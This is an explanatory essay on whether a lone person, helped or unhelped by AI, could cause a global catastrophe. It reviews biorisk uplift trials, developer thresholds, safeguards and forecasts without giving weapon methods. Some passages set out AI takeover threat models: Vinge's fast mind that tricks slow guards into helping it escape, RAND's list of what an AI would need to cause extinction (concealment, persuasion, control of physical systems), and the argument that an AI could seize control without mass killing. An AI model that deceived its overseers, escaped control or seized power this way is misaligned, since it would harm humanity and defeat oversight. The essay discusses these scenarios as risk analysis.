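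Commenters on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objected instead that a truly universal computer has unlimited memory and can run any program, whereas nobody can wipe a human brain and load a new program. Large enough differences in speed and memory might therefore amount to a difference in kind. Another commenter said that as a small child he could have followed the rules of logic one symbol at a time without knowing why.

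Ricón illustrates this problem with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. With enough time, a person could do all of its calculations with pen and paper and get the right answer, but would not understand proteins the way a scientist would want to. A modern AI chip can do more than a hundred trillion calculations a second, and a person doing one a minute without sleeping would need about 190 million years to do as many.

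A person with unlimited time and paper could run a superintelligence's program by hand and obtain its plan. But somebody would have to write the program first, and anyone who followed it would be using advanced AI, however slowly. This method therefore can't show that a person could cause a catastrophe without AI.

Vernor Vinge gave the best-known reason to doubt that more time would make up for less intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weak superhumanity", and used "strong superhumanity" for a better kind of mind, as different from ours as ours is from a dog's.

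Deutsch could agree with Vinge about the dog, because he thinks animals aren't universal explainers and speeding them up wouldn't change that. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it in enough detail, and Vinge likewise allows that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. They disagree about whether any mind is beyond humans in the way humans are beyond dogs. The dog example can't settle this, because it shows only that there is at least one large step between kinds of mind, and there may be no further step above humans.

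Vinge also thought that a mind that was merely faster could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly. While one week passed for the guards, the prisoner would have more than 19,000 years to think. He had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually give the guards helpful-sounding advice that led to an escape.

The prisoner closely resembles the planner in the purest version of the original question, who can think for as long as necessary while time stops for everyone else. If Vinge is right, such a person might be very dangerous even without being cleverer than other people. But when time started again, the planner would have to act at normal human speed and would need years to respond to surprises that a fast AI could think through in minutes.

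### Could anything kill everyone?

Vinge, Yudkowsky and the others mostly argue about minds. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the scientist Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study he led at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. His team of three examined whether any AI could physically kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

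The team concluded that exploding all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too widely scattered, and a few thousand of them could eventually rebuild the population. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. The team still considered a pandemic a plausible threat of extinction, because an attacker might be able to exceed that death rate. Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but a deliberate industrial effort to overheat the planet might. Causing extinction in any of these ways would take deliberate effort and be immensely difficult.

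Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. It would need to have extinction as its goal, as an omnicidal person does by definition. It would need control of the physical systems that do the killing, which such a person lacks. It would also need to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough to succeed. A charismatic person might manage some of that, but an AI could talk to millions of people at once.

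The fourth requirement is to keep going after society collapses, to find the remaining survivors. This seems nearly impossible for one person. It would also be hard for an AI, unless it had robots to run the power stations and repair the computers it depended on.

Vermeer concludes that it isn't absurd to think AI could kill everyone, but that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves." "We" here means humanity as a whole, with its armies and factories, so his conclusion isn't evidence that one person could destroy humanity. The study also provides little evidence about the lower threshold of ten million deaths, since even a nuclear war that RAND expects humanity would survive could kill hundreds of times as many.

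The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that nobody can list in advance the methods a far more intelligent attacker would use, so checking three methods proves little. Its more important point is that an AI could take control without killing everyone, and would then have as much time as it needed to cause extinction. The Netherlands, for example, had nine million inhabitants but surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam.

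The bombing killed about 0.013 per cent of the Dutch population, and the same share of today's world population is about a million people. On these figures, an AI could take over the world without reaching the threshold for a global catastrophe. But the comparison makes conquest look too easy, because the German army had already invaded and was winning, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The objection is still good, because Vermeer's calculations concern how hard it is to kill people who are free to hide and defend themselves.

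### If brilliant people haven't destroyed the world, why would AI?

Many people find this unconvincing. They argue that intelligence can't be all that dangerous, because there have been geniuses throughout history and none has destroyed the world.

The objection is right that intelligence alone doesn't give anyone power. In a seminar, the mathematician George Pólya mentioned a theorem that nobody had proved, and his student John von Neumann wrote out a proof a few minutes later. The physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's belonged to a species superior to man. But von Neumann still needed the American government and many thousands of other workers to build the first atomic bombs, which he helped to design.

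However, history is weak evidence about a hostile AI, because so few brilliant people have tried to destroy anything. Suppose that one person in a billion is as clever as von Neumann, and that one in a million would destroy civilisation if they could. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both, among the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived, is about 0.0001. Both rates are guesses, but their product would have to be tens of thousands of times higher for us to expect even a handful of such people in history. Most of those 100 billion also lived before anyone had the technology to kill millions.

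Speed and copying also weaken the comparison. Von Neumann could work on only a few problems at a time, and his abilities were lost when he died in 1957. An equally able AI might think 100 times as fast and run as a million copies, and so do 100 million years of von Neumann's thinking in each calendar year. Ricón isn't sure whether enough ordinary students with enough time could match one von Neumann. But a million von Neumanns could clearly outperform one, at least on problems that they could divide between them and that don't depend on slow experiments.

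Copying also changes how likely ability and malice are to occur together. If one brilliant person in a million wanted to end civilisation, a group of a million brilliant people would include about one such person on average, and the rest might stop them. If an AI had the same goal, none of its million copies would object. But its developers could test the AI thoroughly before copying it, which nobody can do with a million different people.

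## Does today's AI give ordinary people the missing ability?

An AI could make a catastrophe more likely by helping a person who already wants one, even if the AI has no goals of its own. This case falls between a person planning alone and an AI acting independently. The person would supply the motive and do the physical work, and the AI would supply knowledge that otherwise takes years to learn.

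### Are the able and the willing different people?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei discusses Joy's fear that technology would give extreme individuals the destructive power of states. Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and Amodei thinks people with one may be less likely than average to have the other. Someone able to start a deadly epidemic probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and so has a lot to lose. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as Kaczynski and apparently Ivins, but thinks they become famous because they are so unusual.

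He worries that AI will break this link by giving an expert's skill to a violent loner who could never have acquired it. In his words, renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people".

Suppose that 80,000 people are able to kill millions, and that one person in a million wants to. If ability and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.08. If able people are only a tenth as likely as others to want to, the number is 0.008. Now suppose that AI gives the ability to another 32,000 people, who are as likely to want to as the average person. They add 0.032, for a total of 0.04. The number of able people has grown by 40 per cent, but the expected number with both ability and motive is five times as high, because the newcomers don't have the experts' reasons to behave well.

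If AI instead gave the ability to one person in ten, we would expect about 800 dangerous people. These rates are invented, but they show that Amodei's argument has some force even if AI helps only a few people, and becomes alarming only if AI removes most of the skill barrier.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard anyone make, is that people might not use AI to kill on a huge scale even if it could help them do so. Most violent loners are disturbed and unpredictable. A biological attack might infect the attacker, can't easily single out the people the attacker hates, and doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent loners have. The work would also take months, even with an AI explaining every step, and most such people may not have the patience.

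Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". A disturbed person's motives can change for any reason or none, and some attackers have already used chatbots, though not for biology. Terrorists with an ideology can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but thinks that over a few years and across millions of people there is a serious risk of a major attack, possibly killing millions.

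The historical record supports the objection about motive better than the one about patience. Branwen found that many attackers could easily have killed more people than they did, which suggests that most of them would not want an easier way to kill millions. But the lone terrorists whom Schuurman and colleagues studied typically prepared for months or even years.

Amodei adds that a wish to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". That is true if the weapon always works, but when an attack can fail, it matters a great deal how much AI improves the attacker's chance of success.

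### What happened when beginners used AI in a laboratory?

Early studies tested plans on paper. In a 2024 RAND study, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest asked teams to act as attackers and plan a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some also had a chatbot. They found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. Those chatbots are now very out of date, and even a good plan wouldn't have shown that anyone could carry it out.

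In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five harmless tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

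The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. AI made no significant difference, and both groups did much worse than anyone had predicted:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8 per cent | 40.4 per cent |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0 per cent | 27.0 per cent |
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) | 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) |

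The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them. The result is decent evidence against an enormous effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

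Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest for growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less reliable than the main comparison.

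Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's range for a typical task includes a doubling but not a tripling.

The effect was small even though the models had already beaten experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a beginner often can't do either. On one task, the models frequently gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone than by reading. Over the eight weeks, participants who used AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

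Better training in how to use AI might have changed the result, since everyone got only four hours and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells.

The trial also complicates the sceptics' case about tacit knowledge. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, a skill that was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. The five who completed all the core tasks without AI had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and a patient planner could spend a hundred times as long. But these beginners had a fully equipped laboratory and every material they needed, and they didn't have to conceal their work. They also never had to combine the tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that they could have.

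### What would this do to the risk of an epidemic?

Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk implied by test results like these. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent. Their median estimate was 1.5 per cent if AI were to reach several levels of ability, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

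The lower rate implies about one such epidemic every 330 years, and the higher rate one every 67. The question covers epidemics caused by states and groups as well as lone actors, and its threshold is 100,000 deaths, a hundredth of ten million. If one in ten of these epidemics killed at least ten million people, which is a guess, the yearly chance of a global catastrophe from this source would rise from 0.03 to 0.15 per cent.

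*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* focuses on lone attackers and combines historical cases with expert estimates. In its scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year by the paper's estimate. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. With an average that high, a few epidemics would probably kill more than ten million people.

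A rough calculation from the counts in the trial by Hong and colleagues gives about seven points as the largest increase compatible with the main result, at the 95 per cent confidence level. So mid-2025 models probably did not give beginners a ten-point increase, at least within eight weeks. Graduates with newer models and more time might well get more help.

Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved closer together.

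The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, an outbreak would be twice as likely. They presumably expect the risk to rise less than beginners' success rate because they think that much of the risk comes from people who already have the laboratory skill, or that other obstacles would still stop most beginners.

### Where do developers place their models?

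Developers can't wait for a long trial of every new model, so they test each one themselves and decide whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks, describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

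In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

These decisions can sound more reassuring than they are. A lone beginner who wanted to kill people would not need a new kind of weapon, so the first threshold is the one that matters for Amodei's argument. Anthropic already treats its best models as past that threshold, partly as a precaution. It hasn't shown that a beginner with one of these models could finish the work, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that most beginners with the models of mid-2025 could not.

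The second threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. A model now meets it only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder for a model to meet.

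To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave people with relevant expertise 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. The task had two versions, with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one version and 14 in the other said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Fifteen working days is about 120 hours, so the model seems to have made the work roughly seven times as fast.

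The quality of the work was much less impressive. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at searching the literature and computation, but bad at judging which ideas were really new and which technical details mattered. The time saved is also only an estimate, because it depends on the graders' judgment of how long the work would have taken without the model.

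The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but has little faith in the method. He thinks Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, without stating what result would have put the model above the threshold. Each model is slightly better than the last, so no single release looks like the moment to raise the alarm. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Earlier that year, he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process for such decisions was breaking down.

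His objection to the lack of a preset threshold is strong. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the company's standards had changed. But a preset threshold would have problems too, since nobody knows which score on a 16-hour task corresponds to a real danger.

### How much do the safeguards matter?

Ordinary people don't get the full ability these tests measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and only organisations Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

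Amodei accepts that people can trick any model into ignoring its training, so Anthropic also runs separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers. For some models, these programs account for close to 5 per cent of running costs. Some other companies have similar filters, but not all do, and a malicious person needs only one sufficiently capable model without good safeguards. Amodei worries that competition will tempt companies to drop their filters to save money.

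A filter that misses some malicious requests can still be useful, because it also gives the company chances to notice who is making them. As an invented example, suppose that a filter stops 99 malicious requests out of 100, and that each blocked request has a 5 per cent chance of getting the user banned or reported. Without that risk, a person who kept trying would eventually get an answer. With it, the chance of getting even one answer before being banned or reported is only about 17 per cent, and a long project would need many answers. However, a banned person might come back under another name.

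### Who has misused AI so far?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, several of which involved biology. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* account saying that the users were scientists and that Anthropic couldn't tell whether their research was legitimate. The company blocked them because missing a real plot could have led to great harm. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the findings before publication, called them examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

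None of these cases looks like Amodei's disturbed loner who gets his skill from AI. If Weber is right, the users were already skilled and had a state's backing. Unskilled people may also have tried, but failed too early to appear in a list of notable cases. Still, these cases fit the view that AI is currently more useful to people who already know what they are doing.

Computer crime looks different. Anthropic reports that single operators, including one politically motivated hacker, attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. It concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers".

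If so, AI has already done for hacking much of what Amodei fears it will do for biology. The two probably differ because an AI can do nearly all the work of a computer attack itself, while in a laboratory it can only tell a beginner what to do. That makes the need for manual work one of the main things still protecting us from unskilled attackers. Amodei worries less about computer attacks because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

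### Experts, long projects and AI that manages the work

Neither the trial nor the developers' tests studied anyone quite like the patient, capable person in the original question. Hong and colleagues chose beginners, while Anthropic's participants had expertise but worked for 16 hours rather than years. A skilled person could get much more out of AI than a beginner, because they would recognise many of its mistakes and need it only for the specialities they lacked. A lone actor might then not have to master every team member's job. Amodei's negative correlation suggests that few such people would want to kill millions, but any who did would be just as dangerous.

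A small improvement at each step could also have a large effect over a long project. A plan with ten hard steps, all of which must succeed, has about one chance in 470,000 of working if each step allows three tries and each try has a 10 per cent chance of success. If AI raised the chance per try to 14 per cent, the 1.4-fold improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task, the plan would have about one chance in 24,500. It would be 19 times as likely to work, but still very unlikely. If AI helped with only half of the steps, the plan would be about four times as likely to work. Hong and colleagues could not have seen much of this effect, because few of their participants got far enough for the gains to build up.

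AI may also take over more of the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's latest model that go beyond answering questions. One measures how much of a laboratory project the model can carry out by itself in a simulation. Another checks its predictions of which hypotheses an experiment will support against 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model that predicted well could save a planner many failed experiments. However, 21 results are too few to show much, and a simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

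An AI that tracked a project for months, noticed what had failed and told its user what to try next would supply persistence as well as knowledge. Amodei's best objection would then be much weaker, because it depends on the disturbed person having to be patient themselves. The user would still have to do the manual work, unless automated equipment did it.

Relying on such an assistant would put someone working in secret at greater risk of discovery. The company that runs the AI can see the conversations, and Anthropic says it passed information from its cases to the authorities where appropriate. As with a team of helpers, if AI made success and discovery more likely in any given month by the same factor, the plan would end sooner but its chance of ever succeeding would stay the same. A person who ran a capable model on their own computer would get the help without the added risk of discovery.

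## Why is the question so hard to settle?

Hong and colleagues could measure how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, but nobody can run a trial of a global catastrophe. As far as anyone knows, no lone actor has ever caused one, so there are no successes to study. People have to estimate the chance from smaller attacks, failed plots and expert opinion, all of which are easy to misread.

### Would survivors know how lucky they had been?

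Observer selection distorts the evidence because only survivors can examine it. Imagine 1,000 safe planets, each with a 1 per cent chance that somebody kills everyone within a century, and 1,000 dangerous planets where the chance is 90 per cent. After a century, people are still alive on about 990 of the safe planets and 100 of the dangerous ones. Historians on all the surviving planets would find that nobody had ever destroyed their world, and those on the dangerous ones might wrongly conclude that it was hard to do.

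A clean record is evidence of safety. Half of all the planets were dangerous at the start, but only 9 per cent of the 1,090 with survivors are. Someone who knew only that they lived on one of those 1,090 could be fairly confident that it was safe.

The objection to this calculation is that we weren't picked at random from a collection of planets. There is one human history, and we couldn't be looking back on it if everyone had died. On this view, we were certain to see a clean record, so seeing one shouldn't change our estimate of the danger. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad counts against the objection. The prisoner could not have observed their own death, but would still have good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

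The dispute over observer selection matters much more for extinction than for smaller catastrophes. If an attack killed ten million people, about 99.9 per cent of humanity would still be alive to record it. Observer selection therefore can't explain why there is no known case of a lone actor killing that many. The record is weak evidence of what one person could do mainly because so few people have seriously tried to kill on that scale.

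Even survivors on a dangerous planet would probably see some signs of the danger. If people often came close to killing everyone, there should also be attacks that killed thousands or millions. We know of none by lone actors, which is mildly reassuring, but we wouldn't expect to see such attacks if the weapon either failed completely or killed everybody.

The Cold War shows how hard it can be to interpret a disaster that didn't happen. In the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Rees wrote that the superpowers could have "stumbled towards Armageddon through muddle and miscalculation". Either sound deterrence or good luck could explain why they never fought a nuclear war. Historians can look for close calls, but a lone plotter who nearly succeeded might leave no trace of how close they had come. One known close call came in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a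 warning of American missiles was false.

### Why don't believers publish their evidence?

The most direct way to convince a sceptic that one person could kill millions would be to explain how, but a convincing explanation would also help anyone who wanted to do it. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. People who take it seriously keep the most alarming details to themselves, so sceptics have to judge claims they can't check.

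In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad examines an estimate by Toby Ord, another philosopher, that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Thorstad writes that he has struggled to get its members to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be, so he went through the arguments in Ord's book *The Precipice* one at a time.

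Thorstad found mostly familiar facts in Ord's case that sceptics also accept. Ord describes the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme but leaves out how far it fell short of its aims. He presents Aum Shinrikyo as a group that wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad says is false. Ord then asks what will happen when so many people can create a pandemic that some of them belong to a group like Aum. Thorstad replies that a question is not an argument, and that Ord needs to show that the technology will give such people the means.

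Thorstad makes a strong case that the public evidence doesn't support a figure as high as 1 in 30. The implications for the lower threshold of a global catastrophe, ten million deaths, are less clear. He notes that a thousand-page report on risky virus research, commissioned by the American government, never mentioned existential risk and modelled a death toll of at most 80 million. That is still eight times the threshold for a global catastrophe. But the report concerned research by professionals, and modelling a death toll doesn't make it likely.

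One commenter objected that Ord's estimate covers the whole period to 2100, and that if amateur biology is going to be very dangerous in 2085, there can't be any empirical support for that yet. This is a fair defence of making the forecast, but it also means the number depends heavily on Ord's judgement about technology that doesn't exist.

Those who withhold detail can reply that the public evidence would be thin whether or not the danger was real, because a responsible person who found a workable method would keep quiet about it. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an essay he wrote with Pinker, gives the example of a Canadian team that reported in 2018 having recreated an extinct virus. Some scientists thought the team should not have published its findings, even if the experiment was justified.

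Experts may withhold a method they think is too dangerous to describe, so the lack of public evidence should not be reassuring. But a claim that can't be checked gives a sceptic little reason to believe in the danger. Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a workable method exists. If one does, there is a 90 per cent chance that worried experts will say they know of something too dangerous to describe. If none does, there is still a 60 per cent chance that they will say so, because an untested idea can look convincing. Hearing the claim should then raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 14 per cent. Suppose instead that the experts published a scenario that was 20 times as likely to survive independent criticism if the danger was real as if it was not. Its survival would raise the estimate from 10 to 69 per cent.

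Secrecy also makes it harder for believers to discover their own mistakes. A former Soviet scientist told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could easily copy his programme, but he changed his mind when she took him through it stage by stage. Someone who keeps a scenario from critics can't be corrected in this way. Sceptics have to hold back details too, because explaining exactly why a plan would fail could tell a plotter what to fix.

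Someone who believes one person could cause a global catastrophe could show the details of how to a few trusted critics. The public would then have to trust the critics' verdict, and every extra reader would make a leak more likely. Outsiders still can't check the bomb design from the Nth Country Experiment, for example, because the technical evidence is secret.

### Does it matter whether anyone can imagine a way?

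Detailed stories seem more likely than they are. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be completely suspended. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than either one of them.

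The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to picture. A story about a bitter scientist who plans for twenty years and then kills millions is easy to picture for the same reason. Each detail makes the story more vivid but also less likely, because one more thing has to go right.

Failing to think of a method doesn't show that none exists, even when the person is a leading expert. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed talk of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He was right that the methods he had in mind wouldn't work. But Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and, by his own account, soon thought of a different one, the nuclear chain reaction.

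Both believers and sceptics can misjudge the risk. A believer may describe one route to catastrophe in detail and overestimate its chance of working. A sceptic may show that this route is very unlikely to work and conclude that the whole danger is very unlikely, although there may be many other routes. If there were 200 independent routes, each with a one in a thousand chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 18 per cent.

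That figure is much too high for one person, who couldn't try 200 routes in a lifetime and wouldn't know which one to choose. The routes would also share many obstacles, such as the difficulty of testing in secret, so they would tend to fail together. The sceptic therefore has a stronger case when arguing that an obstacle affects almost every route than when finding a fault in one of them.

Few people search for easy ways for one person to cause a global catastrophe, and anyone who found one would have a reason not to report it, because the information could help someone carry it out. The lack of reported methods is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be if thousands of specialists had searched thoroughly and were free to report what they found.

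### What do past failures say about someone who learns from them?

Engineers can predict how often a machine will break down from how often similar machines have broken down before. Failure rates from past attacks are a less reliable guide to future ones because plotters can adapt. A plotter who learns that the police are watching for one kind of attack can choose another, and a careful planner would avoid plans that had already failed.

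Before September 2001, most aircraft hijackers wanted something they could bargain for, such as money or the release of prisoners. Airlines taught their crews to cooperate, which long experience suggested was the safest response. The hijackers of 11 September had a different aim, so earlier cases were a very poor guide to what they would do. The passengers who fought back on the fourth plane showed that potential victims can adapt too.

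Suppose a scheme contains ten fatal mistakes, and each failed attempt reveals one of them to the next planner. The first ten attempts will fail and the eleventh will succeed. A statistician who treated the ten failures as repeated tries at the same task would calculate, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that the next attempt had at most a 26 per cent chance of success.

Real plotters learn much less efficiently than this. Lone actors don't usually share what they learn with each other, and many are dead or in prison after their first attempt. Governments also study failed attacks and can change their defences before the next one. Past failure rates could therefore overstate future risk as well as understate it. They are least useful for assessing the patient person in the original question, who would have decades to read about other people's mistakes.

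### The bet between Rees and Pinker

A public bet should make a dispute easier to settle, because both sides have to say in advance what would prove them wrong. Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for long-term wagers, that bioterror or a biological error would cause a million casualties in a single event. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. The threshold was well below ten million deaths, since "casualties" would ideally include people who needed hospital treatment.

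Rees expected that by 2020, thousands or even millions of people could cause a biological disaster. He worried about individuals with the mentality of computer virus designers as well as organised terrorists, and thought governments would enforce regulations about as well as they enforce drug laws. He included errors in his prediction because an accident could do as much damage as an attack. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, thought that people who destroyed the world would probably be surprised to have done it, since even reckless people need a world in which to pursue their goals.

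Pinker argued that disasters seem probable when they are easy to imagine, and that people regard pessimists as serious and optimists as naive. He thought any extreme, specific event that had never happened before was unlikely. The worst successful cases of biological terrorism he could find were an attack by an American cult that made 751 people ill and killed nobody, and the anthrax letters that killed five. He also argued that very few people have both the wish and the skill to kill on a huge scale.

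Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties in 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Pinker would win if it had spread to people from animals, while Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, even if nobody had meant any harm.

When the bet came due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but Rees and Pinker immediately agreed to wait because they couldn't dismiss the possibility of a leak. By June, the laboratory theory had gained support, and they were warning that the bet might never be settled.

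In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Matt Ridley explains how the bettors tried to end the uncertainty. They agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had said that the virus more likely than not came from a laboratory. Ridley, who believes that it did, pointed out that most of the agencies had expressed no view and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed.

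Rees and Pinker had agreed to settle their bet using a forecasting question, Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The agencies stayed silent, so the question resolved as "no" and Pinker won. But when Ridley asked Pinker for his own opinion shortly before the deadline, he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent. Rees also thought the odds had moved towards a leak. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, accepted that winning "does not resolve the scientific question".

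The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had come to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence, but still considered a natural origin plausible. The agency based this on a new analysis of existing intelligence, not on new evidence. In June 2025, an expert panel set up by the WHO (2025) reported that it had not received much of the information it needed, and the organisation's head said that all hypotheses had to remain under consideration. In Nature's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the panel's original 27 members write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. American politicians were still arguing about the question at a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

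Even with a certain answer, we would learn little about what a determined lone actor could do. Proof of a leak would be important evidence about how much harm a small act can do, since it would show that a mistake at a professional laboratory could kill more than ten million people. It wouldn't show that one person working in secret could do the same on purpose. If an animal origin were proved, we would know only that no such event had happened by the deadline. If Rees had put the chance of one at 50 per cent and Pinker at 1 per cent, a period without one would be only about twice as likely on Pinker's view as on Rees's.

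### Could forecasters agree?

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament handled uncertain origins better. For a question about laboratory leaks, the organisers planned to ask a panel of experts how likely each outbreak was to have come from a laboratory. If the panel said 30 per cent, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of a leak. This avoids forcing a yes or no answer about an uncertain event, although people could still dispute the choice of experts.

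The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risks. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the specialists' median estimate of the chance that disease would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, was 1.01 per cent. That was about 84 times the superforecasters' median of 0.012 per cent. The figures combine natural and engineered diseases, but the experts were more worried than the superforecasters about engineered ones in particular.

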